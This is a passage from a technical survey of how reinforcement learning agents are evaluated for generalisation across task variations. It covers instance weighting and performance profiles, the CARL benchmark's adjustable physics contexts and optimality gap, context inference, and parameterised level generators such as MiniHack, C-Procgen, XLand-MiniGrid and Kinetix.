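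1. **Random sampling with replacement.** Common instances are more likely to come up, and the same instance can come up more than once.
2. **Random sampling without replacement.** Each instance can come up only once, and the researcher rescales the weights of the chosen instances so that they sum to one.
3. **Clustering.** An algorithm called k-means sorts the instances into groups with similar parameter values. The researcher tests the real instance closest to the centre of each group and gives it the combined weight of the whole group.

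Clustering generally gave the best estimates, and they varied less between attempts. In the traffic task, clustering became reasonably accurate once the budget covered about half the family. Sampling with replacement gave estimates that were right on average but varied a lot.

The researchers changed the weights of the hard intersections, where vehicles waited more than 20 seconds on average. Sampling without replacement tended to make controllers look better than they were when these intersections were rare, and made them look worse when the intersections were common.

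A likely reason is that the procedure counts common instances twice, since they are more likely to be sampled and also get more weight in the sample. Suppose each instance in one half of a large family is three times as common as each instance in the other half. The common half should contribute 75% of the average. In a small sample, it makes up about 75% of the instances, but each of these also has three times the weight of the others, which raises the half's contribution to about 90%. This problem disappears when all weights are equal, as they were in the three control tasks, where the method worked well.

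Even with clustering, training on half of the traffic family takes 82 runs for each method. That count includes only one run per instance, although results can vary between runs on the same instance. Jayawardana and colleagues warn that k-means works less well when many parameters describe an instance, and recommend sampling with replacement in that case.

Clustering needs parameters whose values reflect how similar two instances are, such as lane length and traffic flow. A researcher who has only seeds must sample instances at random.

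### Performance profiles

Jayawardana and colleagues also recommend reporting more than an average. A performance profile shows how a method's scores are distributed over the family. For delays, the profile can be a curve showing, for each possible delay, the weighted share of instances on which the method's delay is no greater than that value, so a higher curve is better.

In the made-up city with 80% quiet intersections, method A keeps the normalised delay at or below 0.8 at 80% of intersections, and B at none. At a limit of 1.2, A still meets the limit at 80% of intersections, and B meets it at all of them. The curves cross, so A is better for a city that wants the shortest delays at most intersections, and B for one that wants to avoid very long delays anywhere. The average delays, 0.76 for A and 0.92 for B, favour A and don't show this trade-off. If one method's curve is never below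 the other's and is above it somewhere, that method also has the better average.

Performance profiles come from research on optimisation software. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommended them for reinforcement learning and added bands to show the uncertainty of each curve. Jayawardana and colleagues applied them to the instances of a single task, profiling the traffic controllers on 80 instances chosen by clustering.

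A profile weights instances the same way as the average, so a different context distribution changes both. One method stays ahead of another under every weighting only if it does at least as well on every instance.

### From single instances to generated levels

These experiments evaluate learning algorithms. Jayawardana and colleagues explicitly set aside whether one policy can handle many instances. They tested each policy on the instance it was trained on, so the results do not measure generalisation gaps or show how an agent trained at one intersection would perform at another.

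Two years later, part of the same group took up that question in *IntersectionZoo* (Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which an agent controls the speed of some of the cars near an intersection to reduce the emissions of all of them. It covers 16,334 intersections in ten US cities and about a million traffic scenarios. Researchers can train a policy on some of a city's intersections and test it on the rest or in another city. Popular algorithms generalised poorly. The data also address the problem of weights, since short lanes make this kind of driving harder and a designer who included too many of them would make the task look more difficult than it is.

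Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) write in *Contextualize Me* that the more random a procedural level generator is, the less control researchers have over the context. They add that such underspecification can make evaluation harder, citing the 2022 study by Jayawardana and colleagues.

The study does support part of that inference. A ranking can depend on the mix of instances and on how hard they are for each method, and that mix is usually unstated when a generator makes the levels. Take the two platform-game agents from the previous section, which tied at 80% when half the levels were long. Agent A failed 40% of the long levels and no others, while agent B's failure rate didn't depend on length. If the designer had made only a quarter of the levels long, A would have averaged 90% and B still 80%. Someone who sees only the scores and the seeds can't tell how much the ranking depends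 on that choice. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends that researchers state exactly which instances they use for training and which for evaluation.

The claim that random generation itself makes evaluation harder needs other evidence, because Jayawardana and colleagues criticised tests on single instances. A Procgen test averages over many levels, which is close to what they recommend. It also takes much less computation than their own tests, since testing a trained agent on another level requires one more episode rather than another training run. A researcher can therefore estimate the average for a given generator quite precisely. All agents on the same benchmark face the same mix of levels, so the comparison is fair for that mix, though not necessarily for any other.

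The study's cartpole, pendulum and half-cheetah families came from CARL, a benchmark that Benjamins and colleagues had built around explicitly defined parameters. The rankings changed there too, but the study did not compare such parameters with generated levels. When parameters are named, a reader can see how much weight each value gets in the average and recalculate it with different weights, but someone still has to decide how often each value should occur.

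## Defining the distribution by named parameters: the CARL benchmark, 2021 to 2023

Before 2021, several studies trained CartPole agents on some pole lengths and tested them on others, but each study chose its own lengths, so the results were hard to compare. Benjamins and colleagues gave this as a reason for building CARL, a library that adds adjustable settings to existing environments and supplies ranges and distributions for those settings. They presented CARL in 2021 and developed the theory behind it in *Contextualize Me*, published in a journal in 2023.

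Benjamins and colleagues propose drawing contexts from a distribution that the researcher states explicitly, such as pole lengths spread evenly between half and one and a half times the standard length. The researcher can then plot performance against pole length and see where it begins to fall. They consider this more informative than a single average over all test instances. They compare their design to the helicopter task with adjustable wind. It also resembles the physics tests of Packer and colleagues, but it covers more environments and lets the user choose the ranges.

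### Familiar environments with adjustable physics

By 2023 CARL had 20 environments. Most are standard control tasks, such as CartPole, landing a spacecraft or making a simulated robot walk. Two more unusual tasks are designing RNA molecules that fold into a given structure and playing Super Mario levels. In most environments the agent receives a list of numbers, whose length ranges from two in the simplest task to 299 for a humanoid robot. In the car-racing and Mario environments it receives images.

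A context feature is a setting that the researcher can vary. In Fetch, where a robot has to move to a target, the features are gravity, friction, joint stiffness, damping, motor strength, the mass of the torso, and the size and distance of the target. CARL has 145 features, up from 131 in the first version, and 91% of them can take any value in a range. Changing a feature affects the dynamics in 99% of cases and the reward in only 4%. CARL therefore mainly tests whether agents can cope with different physics. It is much less suited to finding agents that pursue the wrong goal, like those that ignored the coin in CoinRun.

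Some parameter values make no sense, so someone has to set limits. If gravity in Fetch were negative, for example, the robot would float away and could never reach its target.

Researchers can hide the context from the agent or add it to the observation, which they call concatenation. A context-blind CartPole agent receives four numbers that describe the motion of the cart and the pole. A context-aware agent can receive the pole's length as a fifth.

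### Changing one setting at a time

Benjamins and colleagues used SAC, a common algorithm for continuous control, to train a context-blind agent on the standard version of Pendulum, the swing-up task. They then multiplied one feature at a time by 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2.2, and tested the agent for ten episodes at each value.

Changing the limits on the starting angle and starting speed made hardly any difference. The agent was much more sensitive to gravity, the pendulum's length, its maximum speed and the time step of the simulation. The agent did badly when the maximum speed was below 0.7 times its standard value, but the task abruptly became much easier just above that threshold. Performance declined gradually towards both ends of the range of lengths.

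The equation for the pendulum's speed helps to explain the effect of length:

$$\dot\theta_{k+1} = \dot\theta_k + \left(\frac{3g}{2l}\sin\theta_k + \frac{3}{ml^2}u_k\right)\Delta t$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle from upright, $g$ gravity, $l$ the length, $m$ the mass, $u$ the force of the motor and $\Delta t$ the time step. Doubling the length halves the effect of gravity but divides the effect of the motor by four, so the motor is half as strong relative to gravity. At a tenth of the length, gravity has ten times the effect and the motor a hundred times. A policy that learned how hard to push at the standard length will push too weakly at double the length and far too strongly at a tenth of it.

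Some versions are harder even for the best possible policy, and a few may be impossible, so lower returns don't always reflect poor generalisation. The agent had also trained in only one context, so it had no chance to learn that the physics could vary.

In an earlier experiment called "Landing in Space", Benjamins and colleagues did vary the training contexts. They trained DQN agents to land a spacecraft under 100 gravities drawn from a normal distribution centred on Mars's gravity (3.7 m/s²), with a standard deviation of 1.45 m/s². About 95% of draws from this distribution fall between 0.9 and 6.5 m/s², a range that includes the Moon's gravity. Pluto's gravity is below this range, and those of Earth, Neptune and Jupiter are above it.

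On Mars and the Moon, agents that could observe gravity earned more reward and crashed less often than context-blind agents. Outside the training range, results depended on whether gravity was lower or higher, a difference that a single average over all the unfamiliar planets, from Pluto to Jupiter, would have hidden. Crashes were rarest on Pluto, where low gravity gives the agent more time to land, but fewer landings there earned a high reward, probably because the agents burned fuel preparing for a harder descent. Both kinds of agent sometimes landed on Earth and Neptune but crashed more often as gravity increased.

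More variation usually made learning harder in these early experiments, but in the Mario environment an agent learned faster and performed better when Mario's inertia varied more. The researchers attribute this to the low inertia values, which make it easier for Mario to move and so help the agent explore.

### Inside and outside the trained ranges

With two settings, the contexts form a map, and a researcher can choose which parts of it to use for training. The 2021 survey of 55 environments contains an example with friction and gravity. During training, either friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. On a chart, these training contexts form two lines that meet at a corner. The survey then distinguishes three kinds of test:

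| Kind of test | Example contexts (friction, gravity) | Relation to training |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | (0.5, 1) and (1, 1) | On one of the two lines |
| Combinatorial interpolation | (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) | Each value is familiar, but the combination is new |
| Extrapolation | (0.2, 0.5) and (1.1, 1.5) | At least one value lies outside its trained range |

Benjamins and colleagues define the area for combinatorial interpolation as the convex hull of the training contexts, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. In this example, the hull is a triangle that excludes both contexts in the second row. The table's description, which uses the range of each value, fits the examples better.

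An agent trained on the two lines never experiences low friction and low gravity together, so it can't learn how their effects combine. Widening the lines into bands gives it some experience of both changing at once. If the two settings vary independently, the training contexts fill a rectangle that includes every combination within the ranges.

Benjamins and colleagues used all three shapes in CartPole, varying the pole's length and the update interval (the time between the agent's actions). They trained agents for 100,000 steps with C51, a relative of DQN that predicts a whole distribution of returns. For each shape, they drew 1,000 training contexts and 1,000 test contexts, and repeated the training ten times.

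When the training contexts filled a rectangle, both context-blind and context-aware agents did fairly well inside it and in fairly large areas outside it, with the context-aware agents doing well over a larger area. Both had the most trouble when a long update interval was combined with a very short or very long pole. The context-aware agents coped better with long intervals, and this advantage was greatest, to the researchers' surprise, in agents trained on the two thin lines. Neither kind of agent reliably handled unseen combinations or values outside the trained ranges.

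According to the paper, the context-aware agents were given the pole's length and gravity, although gravity didn't vary in this experiment. If this is accurate, they weren't given the update interval, so their advantage at long intervals must have some other cause.

The benefit of seeing the context also depended on which settings varied together. When Benjamins and colleagues varied length and gravity together, the context-blind agents did much better than before. The researchers suspect that the two effects cancel out, leaving less for the agent to adjust to.

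### The optimality gap

An agent may score poorly in a context because its policy is bad or because the context is hard. To separate the two, Benjamins and colleagues compare the agent's return in each context with the best achievable return there. They call the average shortfall the optimality gap:

$$\mathcal{OG} = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\left[G_{c,\pi^*} - G_{c,\pi}\right]$$

Here $G_{c,\pi}$ is the return of the policy in context $c$, and $G_{c,\pi^*}$ is the best possible return in that context. Suppose an agent scores 400 in each of two equally likely contexts, where the best possible returns are 500 and 420. Its optimality gap is the average of 100 and 20, which is 60. An agent that moves at random can have a generalisation gap of zero, but it will usually have a large optimality gap.

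The best possible return is often unknown, but one can approximate it by training a separate specialist agent for each context and using that agent's return. This understates the gap if the specialists learn badly, and a small sample of contexts makes the estimate less certain. The method also requires a training run for every context.

In their main test, Benjamins and colleagues trained one generalist agent on 64 versions of CartPole, with poles 0.5 to 1.5 times the standard length. They also trained 64 specialists, one for each version. The generalist wasn't given the pole's length. It scored at least 30 points lower than the specialists by mean, median and interquartile mean, and it finished about 40% fewer episodes. The same comparison on Pendulum gave a smaller difference.

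Every agent was tested on contexts it had trained on, so the loss in performance comes from handling many contexts with one policy rather than from failing on new ones. The experiment doesn't show how much of that loss comes from hiding the pole's length, because it included no generalist that received the length as input.

### When an optimal policy needs the context

*Contextualize Me* contains a small example of a task that no context-blind agent can solve. The agent chooses between two actions, $a_0$ and $a_1$, which lead to different states. Originally, $a_0$ leads to a state worth 10. In a second context, $a_0$ leads to a state worth only 1. In a third, it leads to the original state, but that state is now worth 1. If $a_1$ always leads to the better state whenever $a_0$ doesn't, the rewards are:

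| Context | Reward for $a_0$ | Reward for $a_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 1 |
| Changed transitions | 1 | 10 |
| Changed rewards | 1 | 10 |

If the contexts are equally likely, a context-blind agent does best by always choosing $a_1$, for an average of 7. An agent that sees the context averages 10, so the best context-blind policy has an optimality gap of 3. The gap depends on the context distribution and equals $9 \times \min(q, 1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability of the original context. It is largest, at 4.5, when $q$ is one half, and is zero when the agent can be certain which action is better.

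Benjamins and colleagues prove that an optimal policy is guaranteed to exist for every contextual MDP only if the policy can depend on the context. "Optimal" here means achieving the best return in every context, which is stricter than achieving the best average return across contexts.

The proof starts from two contexts that have no optimal policy in common. They must share at least one state in which the best actions differ. Otherwise, one could build a common policy by using the first context's best actions in all of its states and the second context's best actions in states that occur only there. In the conflicting state, a policy that receives only the state must act the same way in both contexts, so it is wrong in one of them. A policy that also receives the context can choose the right action in each.

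The theorem doesn't imply that every task requires the context. CartPole rewards the agent for each step that the pole stays up, so one policy that kept every pole balanced would be optimal for all lengths. The generalist may therefore score lower because such a policy is hard to learn, not because different lengths require different policies.

There is also no conflict if the observation reveals the context. A walking robot that can see ice in front of it doesn't need a separate number for friction. Benjamins and colleagues assume that reinforcement learning agents commonly generalise this way, but they don't consider it reliable.

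Their proof also covers only policies without memory. Suppose the three-context game repeats ten times in an episode while the context stays the same. Without memory, the best context-blind agent loses an average of 3 points per game, or 30 per episode. An agent with memory can try $a_1$ once and switch if it earns only 1 point. It loses 9 points in the original context and none in the other two, an average of 3 per episode. It still isn't optimal in every context, because it has to make its first choice without evidence. As in the epistemic POMDP, the agent has to act well while unsure which environment it is in.

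Benad and colleagues tested agents in both situations. In some of their tasks the contexts differ only in things like gravity and motor strength, and a single policy can do well in all of them. In others, a hidden switch reverses or swaps the agent's controls, much as a borrowed laptop may scroll in the opposite direction from your own. A movement that is right in one context is then wrong in the other. These are the average normalised scores over training and test contexts:

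| Agent | Information about the context | No serious conflict | Conflicting contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on varied contexts | None | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Concatenation | Receives the true context | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Amago | Uses memory of earlier steps | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The results match the theory closely. Seeing the context made no difference to the average when there was little conflict, but it made a large difference when there was more. Amago did about as well as the agent that received the true context. It also uses a different learning algorithm and a much larger network, so memory may not account for all of its improvement over the first agent. Its score still shows that an agent can cope with conflicts without being told the context.

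### How much the observation already reveals

Varying gravity or friction doesn't guarantee that a benchmark tests whether agents can work out the context. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, propose measuring how much the context would add to what the agent already sees. They call this quantity predictive headroom:

$$I(c; s' \mid s, a)$$

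This is the mutual information between the context $c$ and the next state $s'$, given the current state $s$ and action $a$. It measures how much better one could predict the next state by also knowing the context. It is expressed in nats, and the result of a fair coin toss provides about 0.69 nats of information.

In one environment, one of four hidden corners attracts a moving point. If the current state gave no information about which corner it was, knowing the corner would improve each prediction by 1.006 nats. In the states the point visited, knowing the corner improved each prediction by only about 0.109 nats, because the point's position and velocity already showed where the force came from.

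A grid with a hidden wind gave a similar result. The context was worth 0.871 nats when averaged evenly over every position the agent could occupy, with every wind equally likely, but 0.077 in the situations the agent actually encountered. Part of the difference arose because the agent spent more of its time next to walls, where the wind couldn't push it any further, but most of it was because the agent drifted with the wind, so its position revealed the wind's direction. Moving the agent to a random position and direction every ten steps raised the figure from 0.078 to 0.411, and moving it every two steps raised it to 0.723.

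A third environment had low headroom for a different reason. Each action failed with an unknown probability, which affected a single step so little that knowing it gave only about 0.06 nats of information, even before accounting for what the state revealed.

Smirnov and colleagues used random actions and trained no policies, so the headroom could be different for a skilled agent. Better prediction also may not improve control, because a hidden change in mass may alter the next position without changing which action is best. Still, their measurements are a good reason to check what the observation reveals before concluding that an agent doesn't benefit from knowing the context.

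### Whether seeing the context helps in practice

Benjamins and colleagues added the context to the observation in several tasks, with mixed results. In Walker, a robot has to walk through a medium with a viscosity between 1 and 2.5 times the default. Agents given the context learned faster, were more stable and reached a higher final return than agents without it. In tests on 200 contexts, the agents without it failed far more often. The best results came from giving the agent only the viscosity and leaving out the settings that stayed the same.

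In Pendulum, with lengths between 1 and 2.2 times the default, seeing the context made no meaningful difference to mean performance. Context-aware agents did better on some new lengths, but context-blind agents did far better over another part of the range. Some runs in which the agent saw every setting never produced a useful policy.

Two years earlier, the same group had used a different algorithm (DDPG) and contexts drawn from a normal distribution, and found that seeing the context mostly helped on Pendulum. The benefit evidently depends on the details of the experiment, which may include tuning. When the researchers searched automatically for good training settings in three tasks, they found them more often and more reliably if the context was hidden. Using the same settings for both kinds of agent can therefore put one at a disadvantage.

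Context can also help when it isn't a physical quantity. A generator makes each of CARL's Mario levels from a grid of random numbers, and the researchers gave some agents that grid as context. Agents with and without the grid did almost equally well on the 16 levels they trained on, but those with the grid got further on 16 new ones.

Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, compared the two kinds of agent again on modified CARL environments, using PPO. They also tried changing the context during training episodes, for example by making the pole slowly longer and shorter while the agent balanced it. In the tests the context always stayed fixed. The scores cover test contexts both inside and outside the trained range:

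| Task and varied feature | Fixed in training, context-blind | Fixed in training, context-aware | Changing in training, context-blind | Changing in training, context-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, pole length | 410 | 429 | 463 | 468 |
| BipedalWalker, position of a load | 92 | 31 | 131 | 151 |
| CarRacing, position of a load | 104 | −86 | 592 | −35 |

When the context was fixed during training, giving the agent access to it helped slightly in CartPole and hurt performance in the other two tasks. Mráz and Biedenkapp suggest that the context-aware BipedalWalker agents overfitted to the three load positions they had trained on. An agent that can read the context can learn a separate behaviour for each of the three positions, and nothing in that training ensures that it behaves sensibly at a fourth.

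The last two columns somewhat overstate the new method's benefit, because they give the best of many patterns of change, chosen by their test scores. This selection could explain part of the modest gain in CartPole. It is less likely to explain the rise from 104 to 592 for context-blind CarRacing agents, although each figure comes from only five training runs. The changing contexts didn't lead agents to explore more. In CartPole, agents visited between 6.5% and 6.8% of the possible states under every method, so the benefit seems to come from experiencing the same states under different physics.

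### Better ways to use the context

Concatenation remains the most common method, according to Biedenkapp, but researchers have developed others. One uses a hypernetwork, a neural network that takes the context as input and produces some of the policy network's weights. If the controls are reversed, a hypernetwork can change the sign of the relevant weights, whereas a network using concatenation has to learn the reversal indirectly. Other researchers have fed the context into a world model, and their agents did better outside the context ranges used in training than agents using concatenation.

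Benad and colleagues built an agent that combines a hypernetwork with memory and never receives the true context. One network summarises the last few steps in eight numbers, which the hypernetwork turns into weights for a small part of the policy. Both networks learn only by predicting how the state will change, without using the reward. On the same scale as before, this agent scored 0.76 where there was little conflict between contexts and 0.80 where contexts conflicted. A hypernetwork agent that received the true context scored 0.75 and 0.77.

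An agent that infers the context can do better than one that receives it if it uses the information better. The eight numbers contained less information about the exact context than those of a simpler version, yet the agent earned more reward. It tracked whether the controls were reversed but largely ignored the exact mass, which hardly affected the best action.

World models don't necessarily learn to ignore such details. Mesbah and Wu fitted linear readouts to a model's internal representation in one room of their grid, and these didn't always work in the other rooms.

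### Objections and replies

Real agents often don't know the context. A robot rarely knows the floor's exact friction, so a test that supplies this value may overstate how well the robot will perform. In 2021, Benjamins and colleagues answered that most applications other than games offer extra information. That is plausible for a known payload but less so for a slippery patch of floor.

Budhraja, Gangrade and colleagues (2026), in *Data Deletion Can Help in Adaptive RL*, use the true context only in training. They first train a policy that receives it, then a second network that estimates it from the last few states and actions. At test time the policy relies on the estimate. The second network has to be trained while the policy acts on its imperfect estimates, because a policy given a wrong estimate behaves differently from one given the true value. The researchers chose CARL over benchmarks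 like Procgen because it let them control the variation.

They report the largest relative shortfall in any test context, compared with the same policy given the true context:

$$\max_{c} \frac{J^*(c) - J_\pi(c)}{|J^*(c)|}$$

Here $J^*(c)$ is the average reward with the true context and $J_\pi(c)$ is the average reward with the estimate. For HalfCheetah, the worst shortfall was 3% to 4% when friction varied. For a spacecraft subject to an unknown sideways pull, it was 24% with one type of estimating network and 147% with another. These results partly answer the objection, because they show that an agent can sometimes replace the true context with an estimate with little loss of reward. However, a good average score for a policy that receives the true context doesn't guarantee that the policy will do nearly as well with an estimate.

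Most of the experiments in *Contextualize Me* use CartPole or Pendulum, simple tasks that researchers had long considered solved. Benjamins and colleagues argue that if agents fail when such easy tasks vary, the variation itself must be the difficulty. Later results also suggest that a more complicated body doesn't necessarily make a context harder to handle. In the study by Budhraja and colleagues, the worst shortfalls were between 3% and 18% for HalfCheetah and between 72% and 149% for Pendulum. Part of this difference arises because Pendulum's best returns can be close to zero, which inflates a relative shortfall. However, none of these tasks has the variety of a generated maze or dungeon, so success on them wouldn't show that an agent could cope with new layouts.

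**The experiments vary too few settings.** Benjamins and colleagues varied at most two named settings at once in the experiments described here. CARL environments have about seven features on average, and testing ten values of each would take ten million combinations. Random sampling can still estimate an average over all seven, but testing every combination is impractical. Results from varying one setting at a time also don't reliably predict what happens when two vary together. With one of Budhraja and colleagues' estimating networks, the worst shortfall on Pendulum was 72% when gravity varied, 84% when length varied and 124% when both did. On Mountain Car, varying two settings together was no worse than varying the harder one alone.

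Some contexts may be impossible. The optimality gap largely deals with this problem, because a specialist will also fail in an impossible context and the difference will be small. But a specialist can also fail because its algorithm learns badly, and then the gap does not show a real weakness. CARL's published baselines use only parameter values at which an agent still did better than complete failure, which excludes impossible contexts and any that were merely too hard for that agent.

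The ranges are arbitrary. CARL was supposed to end the confusion over pole lengths, but *Contextualize Me* uses poles between 0.5 and 1.5 times the standard length in one experiment and between 0.2 and 2.2 times in another. The scale from 0.1 to 2.2 is also lopsided, allowing a tenfold decrease but only slightly more than a doubling. The best defence of the ranges is that they are at least stated, so another researcher can repeat the test with the same range or weight its parts differently. The values can also come from an application, as they did from the planets for the landing task and from Salt Lake City's intersections for traffic signals.

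Biedenkapp, one of CARL's creators, has made the criticism that physical constants are only one kind of context. A robot's battery level depends on what the robot does, so it isn't a fixed condition imposed from outside. A self-driving car that leaves Germany has to obey different speed limits, although the physics of driving stays the same. Named parameters could describe both, but an agent that had dealt only with gravity and friction would have no practice with either.

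## Combining level generators with adjustable parameters, 2021 to 2026

The 2021 survey that criticised testing by random seed recommended combining level generators with named parameters. An algorithm would fill in the details of each level, such as wall positions, and the researcher would set the factors under study, such as maze size.

In such an environment the context has two parts: the settings $\theta$ that the researcher chooses, and the seed $z$ that determines everything else. The expected return of a policy $\pi$ is then

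$$\mathbf{R}(\pi) = \sum_{\theta} p(\theta)\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\mathcal{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}_{\theta,z})\right]$$

The inner term is the average return over many levels generated with the same settings $\theta$. A purely seed-based benchmark gives only the total. With a benchmark that combines seeds and adjustable settings, a researcher can also report the inner term for each $\theta$ and change the weights $p(\theta)$.

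### MiniHack's level descriptions

NetHack's developers wrote a small language for describing the game's levels, and MiniHack lets researchers use it to build their own levels. In one example from *MiniHack the Planet*, a few lines of code pick lava, water or ice at random, draw two rivers of it across a ten-by-ten grid, add two random monsters, turn 5% of the floor into trees and put a staircase somewhere. Every seed gives a different map, but there are always two rivers and two monsters. A researcher can test whether a third river makes the task harder by changing one number.

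The researcher can also fix almost everything. In another example, the walls of a labyrinth, a sleeping minotaur and the apple the agent has to eat are always in the same places, and only the location of the wand that can kill the minotaur varies.

MiniHack lets researchers add difficulties one at a time. In its MultiRoom task, borrowed from MiniGrid, the agent must get through a series of rooms. With two rooms, the baseline agents found the task harder to learn when the researchers added monsters, locked the doors or replaced the walls with lava, and they learned nothing when all three changes were combined. With four rooms, they made progress on the plain version and the version with monsters, but locked doors or lava alone was enough to stop them.

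The paper also reports that its agents solved a small version of the KeyRoom task but not a larger one, and interprets this as an inability to generalise at scale. That interpretation is doubtful because the agents were trained and tested on the full distribution of levels, so they may have failed to find the reward often enough to learn. The paper itself recommends training on a limited number of seeds when studying generalisation.

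One of its experiments did test agents on a task they had not trained on. An algorithm placed walls, lava, a monster and a locked door in a five-by-five room, looking for arrangements in which the agent in training did much worse than a second agent. The first agent trained only in that small room, but it got better at the two-room task with monsters, locked doors and lava.

### Opening up Procgen's generator

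MiniHack's tasks were new, so researchers couldn't use them to explain the many scores already published for Procgen. In *C-Procgen*, Tan, Wang and Wang (2023) modified Procgen's source code to expose the hidden parameters of its level generators. They count more than 200 adjustable parameters across the 16 games, including episode length, reward size, player speed, how much of the map is visible, and details of single games such as the starting size of the fish in BigFish. Researchers can read each level's parameters or change them between episodes, and each game step takes only about 10% longer than in the original Procgen.

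Procgen's difficulty setting is a crude control. Tan and colleagues show that some levels from the easy setting are harder than some from the hard setting.

Ninja is a good example of how seeds concealed the links between level parameters. The player jumps between ledges and avoids bombs. The main parameters are the number of sections, from one to five, the range of gap widths, and the probability of a bomb. The original easy game uses only six combinations. Gaps and bombs always increase together, with a bomb probability of 0 for the narrowest range of gaps, 25% for the next and 50% for the widest, so no combination has wide gaps without bombs. As with length and obstacles in CoinRun, researchers can't separate the two effects by sorting the existing levels, but in C-Procgen they can set the two parameters independently.

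Leaper, in which the player crosses roads and then a river, has the same limitation. In the original easy game, each level has zero to three road lanes and the same number of water lanes, so an agent that can't cross roads would fail on the same levels as one that can't cross water.

### The implicit curriculum

Cobbe and colleagues suspected that a large set of random levels works as an unplanned curriculum, taking an agent from easy levels to harder ones, but they could not sort the levels to check. *Implicit Curriculum in Procgen Made Explicit* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2024) used C-Procgen to look for this curriculum directly.

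They trained PPO agents on nine games, with five runs of 25 million steps for each game. The levels came from the same distribution as in Procgen's easy setting, without any preference for easy or hard ones. Throughout training, the researchers sorted the levels by their parameters and recorded three things for each combination:

- the agent's average score;
- the average size of the loss per sample, where the loss is the error that the algorithm reduces by adjusting the network, and a sample is one step of play;
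- the number of samples.

In Ninja, the agents soon scored well on levels with one section and the narrowest gaps, but reached high scores on levels with five sections and the widest gaps only near the end of training. At any moment, the loss was largest on levels of middling difficulty, and the highest losses shifted from easier combinations to harder ones during training. Tan and colleagues explain that an agent can predict its reward fairly well when it nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, and makes its largest errors when the outcome is uncertain. They found similar patterns in the other games.

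The samples did not follow the loss. Each combination came up equally often at the start of an episode, but episodes on hard levels tended to last longer, so most of the agent's experience came from levels it could not yet learn much from. The researchers measure this mismatch with a ratio:

$$E_i = \frac{\sum_{c} p_i^c\, l_i^c}{\max_{c} l_i^c}$$

Here $p_i^c$ is the share of samples from combination $c$ at training iteration $i$, and $l_i^c$ is the loss per sample for that combination. Suppose easy levels provide 20% of the samples with a loss of 1 each, and hard levels provide 80% with a loss of 0.25. The ratio is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so the average loss is 40% of what it would be if every sample came from the easy levels. Games with a lower ratio tended to gain more from a method that replays high-loss levels more often. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only a handful of games.

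Tan and colleagues also removed some combinations from training but still tested the agents on them. The agents often did well on these unseen combinations. In CoinRun, Heist and Ninja, though, leaving out certain combinations stopped the agents from learning properly. Leaving out others improved the overall score in CoinRun, Heist and Climber, perhaps because those levels had been too hard to be useful for training.

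In Leaper, agents learned the hardest levels sooner when they trained on more combinations of road and water lanes. With the original four combinations, the loss had still not concentrated on the hardest levels after 25 million steps. With six more, which had unequal numbers of road and water lanes, the loss began to shift towards the hardest levels after about 2 million steps. This happened even though the hardest combination's share of episodes had fallen from 25% to 10%, because all ten combinations were equally likely. Allowing all 16 combinations also helped, though less.

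Given these results, a rise in an agent's average score may mean that it has improved on every kind of level, or that it has mastered one more kind while still failing on the rest. A score after 25 million steps also partly measures how far the agent has progressed through the curriculum. On the original Leaper, it probably gives little information about the hardest quarter of the levels, because the agents had barely begun to learn them. An algorithm that masters easy levels quickly could be ahead at 25 million steps and fall behind later.

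The agents in this study had an unlimited supply of levels, so the study does not show whether the same order holds on new levels after training on only 200. Testing this with C-Procgen would be fairly simple and would show whether the generalisation gap comes from all kinds of level or mostly from the hard ones.

### Rules, shapes and buildings

Later environments were often designed with adjustable settings. Many also run on graphics processors, which makes billions of training steps practical. However, a fast environment with varied levels can still be hard to adjust. Craftax (2024), a fast survival game with generated worlds, has richer mechanics than most grid worlds, but Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) point out in *XLand-MiniGrid* that researchers can't easily customise Craftax's tasks.

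XLand-MiniGrid lets researchers set the rules of a small grid world. One rule, for example, turns a blue pyramid and a purple square into a red circle when the agent puts them side by side, and the goal may be to place that red circle next to a green one. A generator builds each task backwards from its goal, adding rules that produce the objects the goal requires, then rules that produce the objects those rules require. It can also add distracting rules that, if triggered, use up a needed object and make the task impossible. Researchers choose the depth of this chain, the number of distracting rules, and the size and layout of the grid. Objects start in random positions in every attempt.

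Nikulin and colleagues supply ready-made collections of at least a million sets of rules at four levels of diversity. To test generalisation, they removed certain types of goal from training and tested agents on 4,096 tasks with those goals. The agent doesn't see the rules, but it has a memory and gets 25 attempts at each task, which is more lenient than a single episode. It still did much worse on the unfamiliar goals, even in the least diverse collection. The researchers advise comparing agents by the 20th percentile of their scores across tasks, because easy tasks dominate the average. This simple change fixes part of the problem that the Procgen study revealed, even when nobody knows which settings make a task hard.

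*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) has far more variety and fewer adjustable parameters. It generates two-dimensional physics puzzles from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. In every puzzle, the agent operates the motors and thrusters to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red. The main parameter is the number of objects, grouped into small, medium and large.

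For the test, Matthews and colleagues designed 74 levels by hand, including versions of pinball and a lunar lander. The generator could in principle produce any of these levels, but the agents never trained on them. After 5 billion steps on random levels, agents solved most of the small test levels and some of the medium ones, while progress on the large ones was slow and uneven. The number of objects may be one reason, but Matthews and colleagues note that large random levels also seem more likely to be unsolvable, which leaves the agent with less useful experience.

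In one test level, a car has to back away from its target to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained only on this level never reached the target in a billion steps. An agent trained on random levels reached it in about 5% of attempts without any practice on this level, and learned to reach it reliably after a little practice. Only two of the 74 test levels showed this kind of advantage. Hand-made tests are easy to interpret, but 74 levels, like the Atari game modes, are too few to estimate average performance over a large family of levels.

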